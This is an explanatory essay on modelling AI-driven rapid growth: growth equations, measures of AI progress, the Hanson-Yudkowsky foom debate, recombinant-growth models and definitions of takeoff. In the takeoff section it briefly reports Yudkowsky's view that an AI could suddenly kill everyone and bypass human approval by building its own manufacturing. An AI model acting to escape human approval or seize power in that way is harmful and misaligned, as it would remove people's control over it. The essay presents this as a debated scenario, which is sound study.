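# How to model rapid economic growth driven by AI: established growth theory and purpose-built models

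## What growth models measure and the terms they use

A growth model is a set of equations that relates how fast a quantity grows to what makes it grow. Growth theory is the branch of economics that has used such models since the mid-twentieth century to explain output in terms of labour, capital and technology. If artificial intelligence (AI) systems can do more and more of what people do, including the research that yields better AI systems, the economy and AI itself might both grow much faster than they have so far. Some researchers study that possibility with the equations of growth theory. Others write purpose-built models, whose main variables, such as intelligence or the length of task an AI system can complete, do not come from economics. Both groups use the same arithmetic and share a handful of terms.

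### Output, growth rates and doubling times

Output is the value of everything an economy produces in a year, corrected for rising prices. For a country the usual measure is real gross domestic product (GDP). The growth rate is the percentage by which output rises from one year to the next, and since each year's growth enlarges the base for the following year, small differences compound. The doubling time makes this easier to see. For a yearly growth rate g, written as a fraction, it is

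$$\text{doubling time} = \frac{\ln 2}{\ln(1+g)}$$

Writers on AI often use 30 per cent a year as the threshold for "explosive growth" in world output. At that rate, output doubles in about 2.6 years and grows nearly 14-fold in ten years. At 3 per cent a year, roughly the pace of the world economy in recent decades, output doubles in about 23 years and grows by about a third in ten years.

Quantities inside the AI industry already grow faster than that, so people in the field tend to quote growth in factors instead of percentages. A quantity that triples every year grows by 200 per cent a year and doubles every seven and a half months. A doubling time of four months means an eightfold rise in a year.

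### Production functions, productivity and elasticities

A production function is an equation for how much output given inputs yield. A bakery's production function would give the number of loaves that its ovens and bakers can turn out in a day. The textbook version for a whole economy is

$$Y = A K^{\alpha} L^{1-\alpha}$$

where Y is output, K is capital (machines, buildings, computers), L is labour, and A is total factor productivity. If the bakery finds a better way to schedule its ovens and bakes more bread with the same ovens and the same staff, its A has gone up.

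Economists cannot observe A directly, so they compute it as what remains after counting the inputs. Suppose output grows by 3 per cent in a year, capital by 3 per cent and labour by 1 per cent, and α is one third. Capital then accounts for 1 percentage point of the growth and labour for about 0.7. The remaining 1.3 points are growth in total factor productivity. Most economists interpret this remainder as technology, though it also includes better management, changes in regulation and measurement error. This accounting also leaves the deeper causes of growth unexplained. *Occupational Tasks, Automation, and Economic Growth* (Tritsaris, 2025) notes a line of research that treats innovation and the accumulation of inputs as only the proximate causes of growth, and geography, institutions and culture as the underlying ones.

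The exponent α is an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity caused by a 1 per cent change in another while everything else stays fixed. With α at one third, 1 per cent more capital raises output by a third of 1 per cent. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses such elasticities to build its whole account of AI systems that help to improve AI. When one quantity is a simple power of another, as here, the elasticity equals the exponent and never changes. In other cases it can change, and much of the disagreement about AI and growth depends on whether it does.

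The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input replaces another. It is the percentage by which firms change the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1 per cent. If wages rise by 1 per cent relative to the cost of ovens, and bakeries respond by using 0.5 per cent more ovens per baker, the elasticity is 0.5.

The effect of the elasticity of substitution is easiest to see when one input becomes very plentiful. Suppose an economy has one unit each of labour, capital and output, and the two inputs matter equally at the start. Capital then rises to 100 while labour stays at 1. With an elasticity of 2, output rises to about 30. With an elasticity of 1, as in the textbook equation above, it rises to 10. With an elasticity of 0.5, it rises to 1.98, and no amount of further capital can push it past 2. When the elasticity is below 1, the scarce input limits output.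 Economists who disagree about whether machines will run into bottlenecks may therefore be using the same equation with different values for the elasticity.

### One equation and its three regimes

The production function takes A as given. A model of long-run growth needs a second equation, for how A itself changes, and a common choice is

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = k A^{r}$$

The left side is the rate of change of A. The constant k sets the overall pace, and r determines how much the current level of A speeds up or slows down further progress. The philosopher Toby Ord takes this as the standard form in his study of AI systems that improve AI, *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate, k times A to the power r − 1, from which three regimes follow.

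When r is below one, A keeps increasing but its growth rate falls. At r = ½, for instance, A grows with the square of time. When r equals one, the growth rate stays at k, which is ordinary exponential growth. When r is above one, the growth rate keeps rising, and the solution of the equation reaches infinity at a finite date, called a finite-time singularity.

The exponent r is again an elasticity, so 1 per cent more A raises the speed of progress by r per cent. Cunningham and colleagues use the same dividing line. They say AI progress shows self-sustaining acceleration if this elasticity exceeds one when summed over all the routes by which better AI feeds back into research, with outside inputs such as human labour and computing power ("compute") held fixed.

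The regimes look alike at first but later diverge. For example, if A starts at 1 and k is 0.03, growth begins at 3 per cent a year in every regime.

| Years elapsed | A when r = ½ | A when r = 1 | A when r = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.32 | 1.35 | 1.43 |
| 20 | 1.69 | 1.82 | 2.5 |
| 30 | 2.10 | 2.46 | 10 |
| 33 | 2.24 | 2.69 | 100 |
| 33⅓ | 2.25 | 2.72 | infinite |

For r = 2 the solution is A = 1/(1 − 0.03t), and the denominator reaches zero after 33⅓ years. Steady 3 per cent growth would multiply A by only 2.7 in that time. But after the first ten years the two paths differ by only about 6 per cent, a gap that a modest error in the data could hide. It is therefore hardest to estimate r from historical data early on, when the estimate would be most useful.

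The singularity can be centuries away even when the exponent is above one. With r = 1.1 and the same k, it is 333 years away.

The infinity in the last row is not a prediction either. In the r = 2 case, the first doubling of A takes 16.7 years and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into 33⅓ years. The twentieth would take about 17 minutes and the thirtieth less than a second. No laboratory, factory or data centre works that fast. Some limit that the equation leaves out must apply before then, and Ord doubts that anyone in the field believes otherwise. He compares the singularity to those in physics, which physicists often treat as a sign of where a model must break down.

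The equation may still be useful before that point. Exponential growth usefully describes the early part of many processes that later level off, and super-exponential growth could likewise fit for a short time in which A rises enormously. Some other equations give super-exponential growth that never reaches infinity at a finite date. The exponent may also change over time. Cunningham and colleagues think it very likely that AI will help with some parts of AI research more than others, which could raise the elasticity above one for a time before it falls again, producing a spurt of progress.

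### What to put in place of A

To apply any of this to AI, a modeller needs a number that can play the part of A. Three candidates dominate the literature.

Algorithmic efficiency is the measure closest to growth theory. It is the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability. If a new method reaches the same level with a third of the compute, algorithmic efficiency has tripled. In a simple example from Cunningham and colleagues, the training time needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. The broader estimates they collect vary widely. One is threefold a year for pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. For all the methods that go into a model, one estimate is 3.5-fold a year and another is tenfold. Over three years, the lowest of these three rates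 compounds to 27-fold and the highest to 1,000-fold. The estimates are uncertain mainly because outsiders have only uncertain figures for the compute behind models released since 2024. Some evidence also suggests that efficiency improves faster for large training runs than for small ones, in which case no single rate describes it.

The Epoch Capabilities Index measures what models can do rather than what they cost to train. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, combines scores from many benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) into one number per model. It infers each benchmark's difficulty from the results of models whose tests overlap. The scale is arbitrary, set so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) scores 130 and GPT-5 (2025) scores 150. According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first "reasoning" models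 appeared, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 held the record in November 2026 with a score of 174. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had led earlier in the autumn with 166. Some of that gap may come from a change in how the index is calculated, since Epoch AI adopted a new statistical method on 4 November. Barry, in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, says the new method gives better-justified uncertainty estimates.

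The index has no true zero, which makes it awkward to use in a growth model. A rise from 150 to 165 cannot be read as a 10 per cent rise in capability, because a different choice of scale would give a different percentage. Growth rates and elasticities are calculated from percentage changes, so a modeller has to convert the index first. Cunningham and colleagues take its exponential, so each added point multiplies capability by about 2.7. This choice is a convention, but they show that their condition for self-sustaining acceleration does not depend on it.

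A single number also hides differences in a model's ability across subjects. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives Astra 170 on mathematics but 164 on software, below the older Claude Fable 5.1's 167. Epoch AI acknowledges that developers can tune models to well-known benchmarks. High scores do not guarantee useful work either. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that the organization tested six models in November, including the two at the top of the index, on tasks from its staff's jobs. None met the standard it expects of an employee.

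The time horizon measures an AI system's capability in hours of human work. METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems, hires skilled professionals to attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software, and times them. It then runs an AI system on the same tasks and fits a curve showing how the system's chance of success falls as tasks take humans longer. The 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives a 50 per cent chance of success. For GPT-5 it was about 2 hours 17 minutes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the figure measures how hard a task is, not how long a system can run unattended.

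*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure and found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) puts the more recent pace at a doubling every four months. The index suggests a similar pace. When Epoch AI launched it, five points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the horizon. At that ratio, 14 points a year would mean a doubling every 4.3 months. However, both measures rely heavily on tasks that a computer can mark, so they may share an error.

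By 2026 the best AI systems had become too capable for METR's tasks to tell them apart reliably. In May METR added a warning to its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its task suite at the time. On 20 November METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The update introduced much longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America reports that some capabilities kept improving exponentially, while models did worse on work that required judgment. When asked to design new tests for AI systems, the models produced none that METR's staff considered useful.

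Equal multiples of an hour are not equal steps in difficulty, even though hours seem a better unit than index points because they have a zero. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recomputed the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming a straight-line relation between difficulty and the logarithm of human time. Difficulty for AI hardly rose across tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. Part of any change in the doubling time may reflect where on the scale the models' horizons were.

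Another objection is that METR's tasks may not represent real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares METR's chart with data that OpenAI and Google have released on their internal use of AI. He finds far shorter horizons on real work, with the gap widening from June to October 2026. Naam is a declared critic and his comparison covers only two companies, but METR also says that its tasks are cleaner than most paid work.

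The newest measurement comes from METR, which spent eleven weeks at Anthropic. It found that scores on the company's own version of the Epoch index have risen since October 2025 at 1.9 times their earlier rate, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8, as quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026). Either the first year of super-exponential growth or a one-off step to a faster steady pace would look like this. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR notes that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow and that easily checked tasks may exaggerate the gain. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR found most useful from the public version.

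### Two approaches, and two kinds of claim

Growth theory and purpose-built models differ in which of these quantities they start from. A growth theorist can replace technology with algorithmic efficiency and keep the rest of the theory. A purpose-built model starts from intelligence, the time horizon, or the time one AI system needs to produce its successor, and uses equations chosen to suit that quantity. Ord traces this second approach to computer scientists such as Ray Solomonoff, who wrote equations for an intelligence explosion in 1985. Researchers still disagree about which approach deserves more trust.

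Both sorts of model can support forecasts and conditional scenarios, which readers often confuse. A forecast is a claim about what will happen, by when and, ideally, with what probability, for example "There is a 10 per cent chance that world output grows by 30 per cent or more in some year before 2045". A conditional scenario describes what would follow if certain premises held. The r = 2 calculation and the main numerical result of Cunningham and colleagues are both conditional scenarios. Cunningham and colleagues find that AI progress would sustain its own acceleration if each added point on the Epoch index raised the productivity of AI research by at least 15 per cent, and they put the present figure, very roughly, at 9 per cent. Their result does not show when, or whether, the figure will reach 15 per cent.

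Turning such a scenario into a forecast also requires judging how likely its premise is to come true, and by what date. If 2045 passes without explosive growth, a forecaster who gave it a 90 per cent chance of happening by then has done badly. But if a scenario's premise never came true, the outcome neither confirms nor refutes the scenario or its equations.

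## Tested growth theory or new concepts: the dispute over method

The dispute over which approach to trust predates the AI systems now in use. In November and December 2008, the economist Robin Hanson, of George Mason University, and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued on the blog Overcoming Bias about whether an AI could improve itself fast enough to overtake everyone else. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013) collects their posts and the comments each left on the other's. "Foom" was their word for very rapid self-improvement.

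In *Setting the Stage*, Hanson listed much that he and Yudkowsky agreed on, including that machine intelligence would more likely than not arrive within a century and that its impact and risk would be almost unprecedented. They disagreed about the chance that a single program would suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put it below 1 per cent and thought Yudkowsky put it above 10. He attributed the gap to their different "abstractions", or concepts that keep some features of a thing and ignore the rest. Hanson took his from research on economic growth, while Yudkowsky had developed his own, which treat intelligence as a search for things that meet a goal.

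### Hanson: use concepts that have a record

In *Abstraction, Not Analogy*, Hanson argued that the right way to describe something depends on the question. A hammer's length and the mass of its head are needed to work out how hard it hits, while its colour and texture matter if it is to be a wall decoration. Neither description is deeper than the other. Hanson thought economists already had suitable concepts for the question of how fast AI might improve itself. He described Yudkowsky's scenario as a sudden speed-up in growth that occurs when more of what a system produces goes back into its ability to produce. What such a system can do depends mainly on what it knows. Economists have studied systems of that kind for decades, and Hanson said that thousands of researchers had tested their concepts on them.

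*Beware Hockey-Stick Plans* argues that feedback alone is not a reason to expect accelerating growth. It gives everyday examples from growth theory: a larger population contains more inventors, cheaper transport allows production on a larger scale, and cheaper data storage lets firms study more of what they do. Each makes further growth easier, yet few nations ever grow a thousandfold or keep accelerating for long. In the equation dA/dt = kA^r, feedback requires only that r is above zero. The growth rate rises only if r is above one, which a persuasive story about feedback does not establish.

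Hanson also cited the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 that a team should use computers to build better tools, then use those tools to build better ones still. In 1968 his group demonstrated the mouse, video conferencing and hypertext. It lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed, and its tools had not made it radically more productive, even at making tools. Hanson thought this was because useful tools need thousands of small insights from a large community of builders and users. Yudkowsky found the comparison with self-improving AI flabbergasting. He thought Engelbart failed because the project had too little recursivity, his term for the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its own improvement. A mouse saves an engineer some time but doesn't change the engineer's thinking. This is a fair reply, but it makes the difference between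 Engelbart's tools and self-improving AI one of degree, and growth theorists can represent degrees of feedback in an equation.

Hanson stated his general rule in *Test Near, Apply Far*: "Far is just the wrong place to try new things." Under this rule, an astronomer who invents a new kind of matter to explain the great voids between galaxies should ask where on or near Earth someone could find or make it, and should trust the theory only after such a check. New concepts are very easy to invent but hard to check, and nobody can check a concept made only for distant events.

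Yudkowsky asked how anyone could have followed this rule before human intelligence existed, and which concepts, tested on the world as it was then, would have predicted the arrival of humans. Hanson conceded that some observers might not have had enough evidence to do a decent job. The rule therefore protects against bad models but does not guarantee that a good one is available. Where none is, people following the rule can only have low confidence in their forecasts. Hanson applied the rule to himself, giving a probability of between a quarter and a half that his own extrapolation from past eras of growth would fail.

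A later essay by Hanson, *Vet Abstractions*, repeats the point as his main criticism of discussions of AI risk and lists some ways to test a concept:

- Find real examples and see whether the abstract claim holds in them.
- Look for patterns in the examples and see which concepts fit.
- If the concept ought to have a symmetry, check that it does.
- If one concept includes another as a special case, apply both and compare.
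- If two related concepts cover the same thing, compare what follows from each.

Several of these tests take only minutes. Two identical bakeries should bake twice as much bread as one, and doubling capital and labour in the textbook production function does double output. A general formula that allows any elasticity of substitution should give the textbook result when the elasticity is one, and it does. But an equation can pass both tests and still fail once machines do the work, because the tests cover only its internal logic.

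The essay's criticism also applies to Hanson's own side. It says educated people place too much trust in the abstractions they learnt at school, and the equations of growth theory are among those abstractions. One reader added that physicians before the twentieth century were respected in their communities but wrong about most things. On that view, how many researchers have used a concept matters less than whether any of them could have found it to be false.

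### Yudkowsky: a category already contains a theory

Hanson's extrapolation put the arrival of animal brains, humans, farming and industry into one class and treated self-improving AI as a possible next member. Yudkowsky objected in *Whence Your Abstractions?* (2008) that calling all of these a "singularity" almost settles the argument by itself. Deciding which cases belong together depends on a view of what caused them. He contrasted two ways to predict that Socrates will die if he drinks hemlock. One can note that other people who drank it died, or one can learn that it contains a substance that blocks the signals from nerves to muscles. The causal method works even when there are no similar cases to count.

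Yudkowsky had set out the principle two days earlier in *The Weak Inside View*. Engineers can calculate a rocket's path to the moon before launch because they can predict each part precisely. For familiar projects prone to delay and overoptimism, it is better to ignore the details and ask how long similar projects took. For something new, where the underlying causes have changed, he thought that both methods fail and that the best one can do is reason about the causes and accept loose conclusions without numbers.

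His main example was Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. Engineers thinking at human speed produced that trend. Extending it to a time when much faster minds design the chips means assuming that the engineers' speed never mattered. He was confident that engineers who thought a million times faster would make faster progress, but he would not say how much faster. He admitted that until Hanson raised the matter, it had not occurred to him that his view should match growth curves.

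This is a serious weakness for anyone who wants to know how fast AI might grow, because "faster" could mean a doubling of the growth rate or a thousandfold rise. Yudkowsky replied that a vague conclusion drawn from the causes can deserve more trust than a precise one drawn from a trend whose causes have changed. He may be right, but this leaves modellers without an exponent, and his later technical report, from 2013, is partly an attempt to supply what was missing.

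In *Disjunctions, Antipredictions, Etc*, a follow-up to the exchange, Yudkowsky also suggests what to use in place of tested concepts. He recommends arguments with several independent routes to the same conclusion, so that the conclusion can still hold if one route fails, and "antipredictions", which sound bold but only reject a narrow possibility. His example is an AI that improves itself explosively on processors running at two billion cycles a second. He reasoned that it would probably need fewer than 10¹⁵ sequential steps (about six days) or more than 10¹⁹ (about 158 years), because the range between them is narrow. So the process should take less than a week or more than a century.

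He called this version naive, and it is open to his own objection to Hanson. He compared it to a lottery, where the numbered balls define the equally likely cases. Nothing defines such cases for how long an AI's self-improvement will take. The argument works only if one spreads probability evenly over powers of ten, across a very wide range, and ignores what is known about how long research takes, which is also a choice of category. The follow-up ends with three tests of a prediction's strength, such as how indignant the forecaster would feel if it failed. These tests may help the forecaster think clearly, but nobody else can carry them out.

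### Recombinant growth: a good fit that tests very little

Yudkowsky's strongest argument against growth theory came in *Underconstrained Abstractions*: a model can fit the data although the data do nothing to support its distinctive parts. He took his example from economics. Weitzman (1998), in *Recombinant Growth*, treats new ideas as combinations of old ones, much as plant breeders cross existing varieties. Yudkowsky described the case in which researchers combine three ideas at a time. From N existing ideas they could then form

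$$\binom{N}{3} = \frac{N(N-1)(N-2)}{6}$$

combinations. A hundred ideas give 161,700 of them and a thousand give about 166 million. Researchers could never examine them all, so growth depends on how many they can get through. Weitzman makes this his main theme: the ultimate limit to growth lies less in producing new ideas than in processing them.

A small calculation illustrates Yudkowsky's concern. Suppose there are a thousand ideas and researchers can examine 10,000 combinations a year. They have 166 million combinations to choose from if ideas combine in threes, and 499,500 if ideas combine in pairs. Either way they examine 10,000, so growth is the same if the same share prove useful. A model that assumed only that there are more ideas than people to examine them would fit equally well. The growth record can support that assumption, but it provides no evidence that ideas combine in threes,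 in pairs or at all.

When people do the research, it makes little difference whether a model assumes that new ideas come from combining existing ones in pairs or in triples, because people examine too few combinations to exhaust either. The choice starts to matter if AI systems do the examining. Suppose they examine a million combinations a year from a stock of 1,000 ideas, ignoring any new ideas they would add. They would exhaust the pairs in six months, but the triples would last 166 years. Two models with identical histories would then give different predictions about whether research soon runs out of combinations to examine.

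When Hanson asked whether this made the whole field useless as a source of concepts, Yudkowsky said it did not. He was using the model only as an example and thought it might be a perfectly good theory. Jones, a leading growth economist, later agreed with Yudkowsky on the narrow point. In *Recipes and Economic Growth*, Jones (2022) writes that the combinatorics plays "essentially no formal role" in Weitzman's growth rate, which he finds disappointing and puzzling.

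Jones then built a model in which the combinations matter, as Yudkowsky's criticism requires. He compares it with a 1997 model by Samuel Kortum. In both models, each possible idea is a recipe of random quality, and the economy uses the best recipe found so far. Let K be the number of recipes researchers have examined, and Z the productivity of the best one.

In Kortum's model the number of recipes, K, grows exponentially, and excellent recipes are fairly common because their quality follows a Pareto distribution, which has a thick upper tail. Productivity, Z, then grows in proportion to K^(1/β), where a higher β means that excellent recipes are rarer. In Jones's model each recipe includes or leaves out each of N ingredients, so K = 2^N, and excellent recipes are much rarer, as in an exponential distribution. Z then grows in proportion to the logarithm of K, and so to N. Productivity grows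 by 2 per cent a year if K grows by 6 per cent a year in Kortum's model with β = 3, or if N grows by 2 per cent a year in Jones's.

Growth data cannot distinguish Kortum's model from Jones's, but patent data might. In Kortum's model, each record-breaking idea raises productivity by a certain percentage on average, so steady growth requires only a constant number of such ideas a year. In Jones's model the improvements are small, so the number has to rise exponentially. Kortum had pointed out that American inventors received about 40,000 patents in 1915, 1950 and 1985 alike. By 2019 the figure was 186,000. Jones also uses a count of "breakthrough" patents, which other researchers identified as novel and influential from the text of patents. That count rose more than 20-fold over the twentieth century.

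The evidence favours Jones, though not decisively. Changes in patent law may explain part of the rise, the breakthrough count was fairly stable between 1950 and 1980, and Jones concedes that economists have no solid measure of innovation.

The choice between these models would matter a great deal if AI made recipes easy to examine. If machines enlarged the set of examined recipes 1,000-fold, productivity would rise tenfold in Kortum's model with β = 3. In Jones's model, multiplying K by 1,000 is like adding about ten ingredients, so productivity would rise by 1 per cent if N were 1,000. Yudkowsky's complaint therefore holds against the recombinant model he read in 2008 but not against growth theory as a whole, because growth theorists can find and test such hidden differences, although this one took them another 14 years.

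Agrawal, McHale and Oettl also apply recombination to AI in *Finding Needles in Haystacks*, which studies AI systems that predict which combinations have the highest potential. Jones notes that, to prevent explosive growth, they assume the effect of additional combinations on new ideas fades to zero. The assumption may be correct, but a model that includes it is not evidence against explosive growth.

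### How far a tested model can stretch

Moore's law has the same problem, because several explanations fit the record. Chips may improve simply as time passes, with investment, though at diminishing returns, or with the thinking that engineers put in. Yudkowsky asked Hanson whether chips would have improved on the same schedule after 1970 if that year's computers could already have run a researcher as capable as a human, at human speed.

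If progress in chips depends only on time, each doubling of chip speed still takes, say, 18 months. If it depends on how much thinking the researchers do, and they always run on the newest chips, the second doubling takes 9 months and the third 4.5. This is the r = 2 case of the growth equation, which reaches a singularity after three years. No data from before 1970 could have distinguished between these two possibilities.

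Hanson pointed to his unpublished 1998 model, *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, which uses the standard idea of learning by doing, that productivity rises with accumulated practice. He called it an early and crude attempt of the kind he thought promising. Yudkowsky objected that it took chip progress as given and only made labour cheaper, without including minds faster than human ones. He then asked how many new assumptions a modeller may add to a tested model before it becomes an untested one, and whether Hanson would accept a model with just as few additions if it predicted much faster growth.

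Hanson answered that the simplest standard models use a single quantity for labour, which already combines the number of workers with their hours, training and speed of thought. Yudkowsky replied that a hundred times as many researchers would achieve less than the original group would in a hundred times as long, because each round of ideas in science builds on the last. He argued that someone with chips 100 times faster could run more researchers or run the same ones faster, and would choose whichever helped more, so the gain must be at least as large as that from running the same researchers 100 times faster.

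That last step assumes that research consists of thinking, but faster thinking does not speed up experiments, chip factories or clinical trials. Even so, the exchange changed Hanson's view a little, and he agreed that a model could reasonably treat the speed of researchers differently from their number. He also told another reader that vetting is a matter of degree, and that confidence in a model should depend on how far the application lies from the areas where others have tested its concepts. That is a sensible answer to Yudkowsky's question, although it gives no formula for the distance. A modeller can keep the tested equation, add a term for thinking speed, and say plainly that the new term is a guess.

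### Economists' own warning

Economists had known since the 1970s that a well-tested relation can fail when circumstances change. Robert Lucas set out what is now called the Lucas critique in *Econometric Policy Evaluation: A Critique* (1976). He argued that the relations economists estimate from past data depend on how people behaved under the policies of the time, so a new policy changes the relations by changing that behaviour.

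In a hypothetical country, families have spent 90 per cent of each rise in income, during years when most rises were permanent. The government now sends every family a single payment and expects them to spend 90 per cent of it. They spend much less because they know the payment will not be repeated. The government's estimate was correct for permanent rises in income, but it applied the estimate to a temporary one.

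Lucas also argued that a model's success at forecasting from quarter to quarter under an existing policy does not show that it can predict the effects of a new one.

Yudkowsky makes a similar argument when he warns about trends whose causes have changed. Economists' estimates of how much additional research raises productivity come from data on research done by people. Increasing that research tenfold meant paying more salaries, training more people and, eventually, hiring less talented recruits. If AI systems do the research, the same increase requires more chips and electricity, so the old estimates may be too high or too low. Economists usually respond to Lucas by building models on things that a policy leaves unchanged, such as people's preferences and the available technology. That approach helps less with AI, because AI changes the technology itself.

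The Lucas critique applies equally to purpose-built models. METR's trend in time horizons between 2019 and 2025 comes from years in which people did most AI research. A modeller who extends that trend into a period of automated research assumes that an old relation will still hold, as does an economist who keeps an old elasticity. But the failure of an old relation is not evidence for any particular new one, so the critique is a reason to widen the range of possible outcomes in both directions.

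### Questions to put to any model

Neither man gave a complete method, but their arguments, together with Lucas's, suggest four questions.

1. *Has anyone checked it on cases with a known outcome?* Growth equations have an advantage here, though a model of self-improving AI can also draw on smaller cases, such as Engelbart's laboratory or the use of computers to design chips. The modeller has to fix the parameters before looking at the result. Otherwise a good fit may show only that the model is flexible.

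2. *Does the data exclude rival models?* A practical test is to write down the simplest rival that fits the record equally well, extend both into the future and see how far apart they end up. The Kortum and Jones models agree on 2 per cent growth but differ between a tenfold gain and a gain of 1 per cent. When the gap is that large, a forecast from one model alone is much too confident.

3. *Does its mechanism survive full automation?* For each constant, ask what has kept it constant. Kortum and Jones both rely on a growing population of researchers to keep productivity rising. If people can copy AI researchers, the supply of chips and electricity may take over that role, and it need not grow at the same rate as a human population.

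4. *Does it predict anything its rivals do not?* The prediction should also be one that people can check before the event that the model is about. Jones's prediction about patents meets that standard. Yudkowsky does better on this question than his reluctance to give numbers might suggest. In *Permitted Possibilities and Locality* he listed outcomes that his analysis ruled out. An AI should not improve itself all the way to the level of a very clever human and then stop. Nor should programmers be able to push an AI smoothly up to human level and well beyond without setting off an intelligence explosion. He also ruled out an economy of many specialised AI systems, each as good as a human in its own field, that trade skills and improve together. He took that last scenario to be the one Hanson thought most likely.

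## Choosing the quantity to model and the past growth to compare it with

Researchers use "takeoff" to mean the period in which AI's influence on the world grows from small to overwhelming. The philosopher Nick Bostrom called a takeoff slow if it lasts decades or centuries, moderate if it lasts months or years, and fast if it lasts minutes to days. AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, points out that it is usually unclear what would show that a takeoff had happened. To settle that, one first has to choose what to measure.

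### World output as the measure

In 2018 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed a test for a slow takeoff that uses only world output. A takeoff is slow if output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. He expected the same pattern at other speeds, with an eight-year doubling before the first two-year one. Doubling in four years takes growth of 19 per cent a year, and doubling in one takes 100 per cent. In a slow takeoff, the world economy would therefore grow about six times as fast as it does now for a few years before growth became faster still.

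Yudkowsky expects no such warning. Discussing the definition in Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), he said he expected growth to stay at about 5 per cent a year until an AI suddenly killed everyone. He argued that world output tends to stay on its trend because so many obstacles delay the use of inventions. Researchers can already design a vaccine in a day, and bureaucracy then delays its use, so an AI that designed one in an hour would barely change output. But an AI that could build its own advanced manufacturing would not have to wait for anyone's approval.

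Yudkowsky also thought that a small gain in ability can bring an enormous gain in influence. He estimated that chimpanzees have at least 95 per cent of what makes a human brain work, but less than 10 per cent of humanity's effect on the environment. Christiano's explanation is that evolution never selected chimpanzees for usefulness. He expects the usefulness of AI systems to rise more steadily because developers do select for it. Yudkowsky answered that this is a reason why the past might not repeat itself, but not evidence for a smooth curve. His reply is fair, though a single jump in evolution is weak evidence for a jump in AI. If Yudkowsky is right, output growth is useless as a warning sign, because growth of 3 or 5 per cent would be consistent both with AI being about to become decisive and with AI hardly mattering.

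Steady AI progress can fail Christiano's test for a less dramatic reason. *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* divides the economy into an AI-driven part and the rest, and points out that the AI-driven part can grow for years while it is too small to affect the total. A reply to the post works through an example in which AI output adds to human output and triples every year. Total output first doubles within a year when AI output goes from 100 to 300 per cent of human output. Four years before the start of that doubling, AI output was only about 1 per cent of human output, so total output roughly doubled over those four years and the takeoff counts as slow. If AI output grows tenfold a year instead, the first one-year doubling starts when AI output is only an eighth of human output. Total output has then risen by only about an eighth in the previous four years, so the takeoff counts as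 fast, even though AI output grew at a constant rate throughout.

Every measure leaves something out. World output omits what AI systems do inside laboratories and armies before anyone sells it, and it can understate gains in goods that become almost free. Suppose half of all spending goes on things that AI makes ten times cheaper. The old basket of goods then costs 55 per cent of what it did. If AI made those things 10,000 times cheaper, the basket would still cost just over 50 per cent. A capability measure such as the time horizon might reflect the difference, but it omits regulation, slow adoption and untested skills. Algorithmic efficiency omits what people do with an AI system after training it.

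Someone worried about losing control of AI needs a measure of capability, while someone planning for wages or tax revenue needs a measure of economic output. But only output and population have long historical records for comparison, and researchers interpret those records in two main ways.

### Separate eras of growth

Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, divides history into a few eras, each with its own constant growth rate. He used a series of world output that the economist Brad De Long had built from population estimates, extended it back to 2 million BC and fitted curves to its 54 points. His revision of May 2000 gives these results:

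| Era | Begins to dominate | Doubling time | Doublings of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 2 million BC | 224,000 years | 8.9 |
| Farming | 4856 BC | 909 years | 7.6 |
| Industry | AD 2020 | 6.3 years | more than 9.2 |

On this account, a new way of producing things starts as a tiny part of the economy and grows at its own, faster rate. Most fast-growing activities slow down once the size of the economy limits them. Very rarely, one transforms the economy so thoroughly that total output starts to grow at its rate. If x is what the old mode contributes and y what the new one does, Hanson combines them as

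$$C = (x^{a} + y^{a})^{1/a}$$

When a is 1, the two are added together. A higher a makes the switch more sudden, and an a near zero makes it very gradual. The best-fitting a is 2.4 for the arrival of farming, which competed with hunting for land and labour, and 0.094 for industry, which grew up alongside farming and helped it. The transition to industry is so gradual that industry's contribution overtakes the older one only in 2020.

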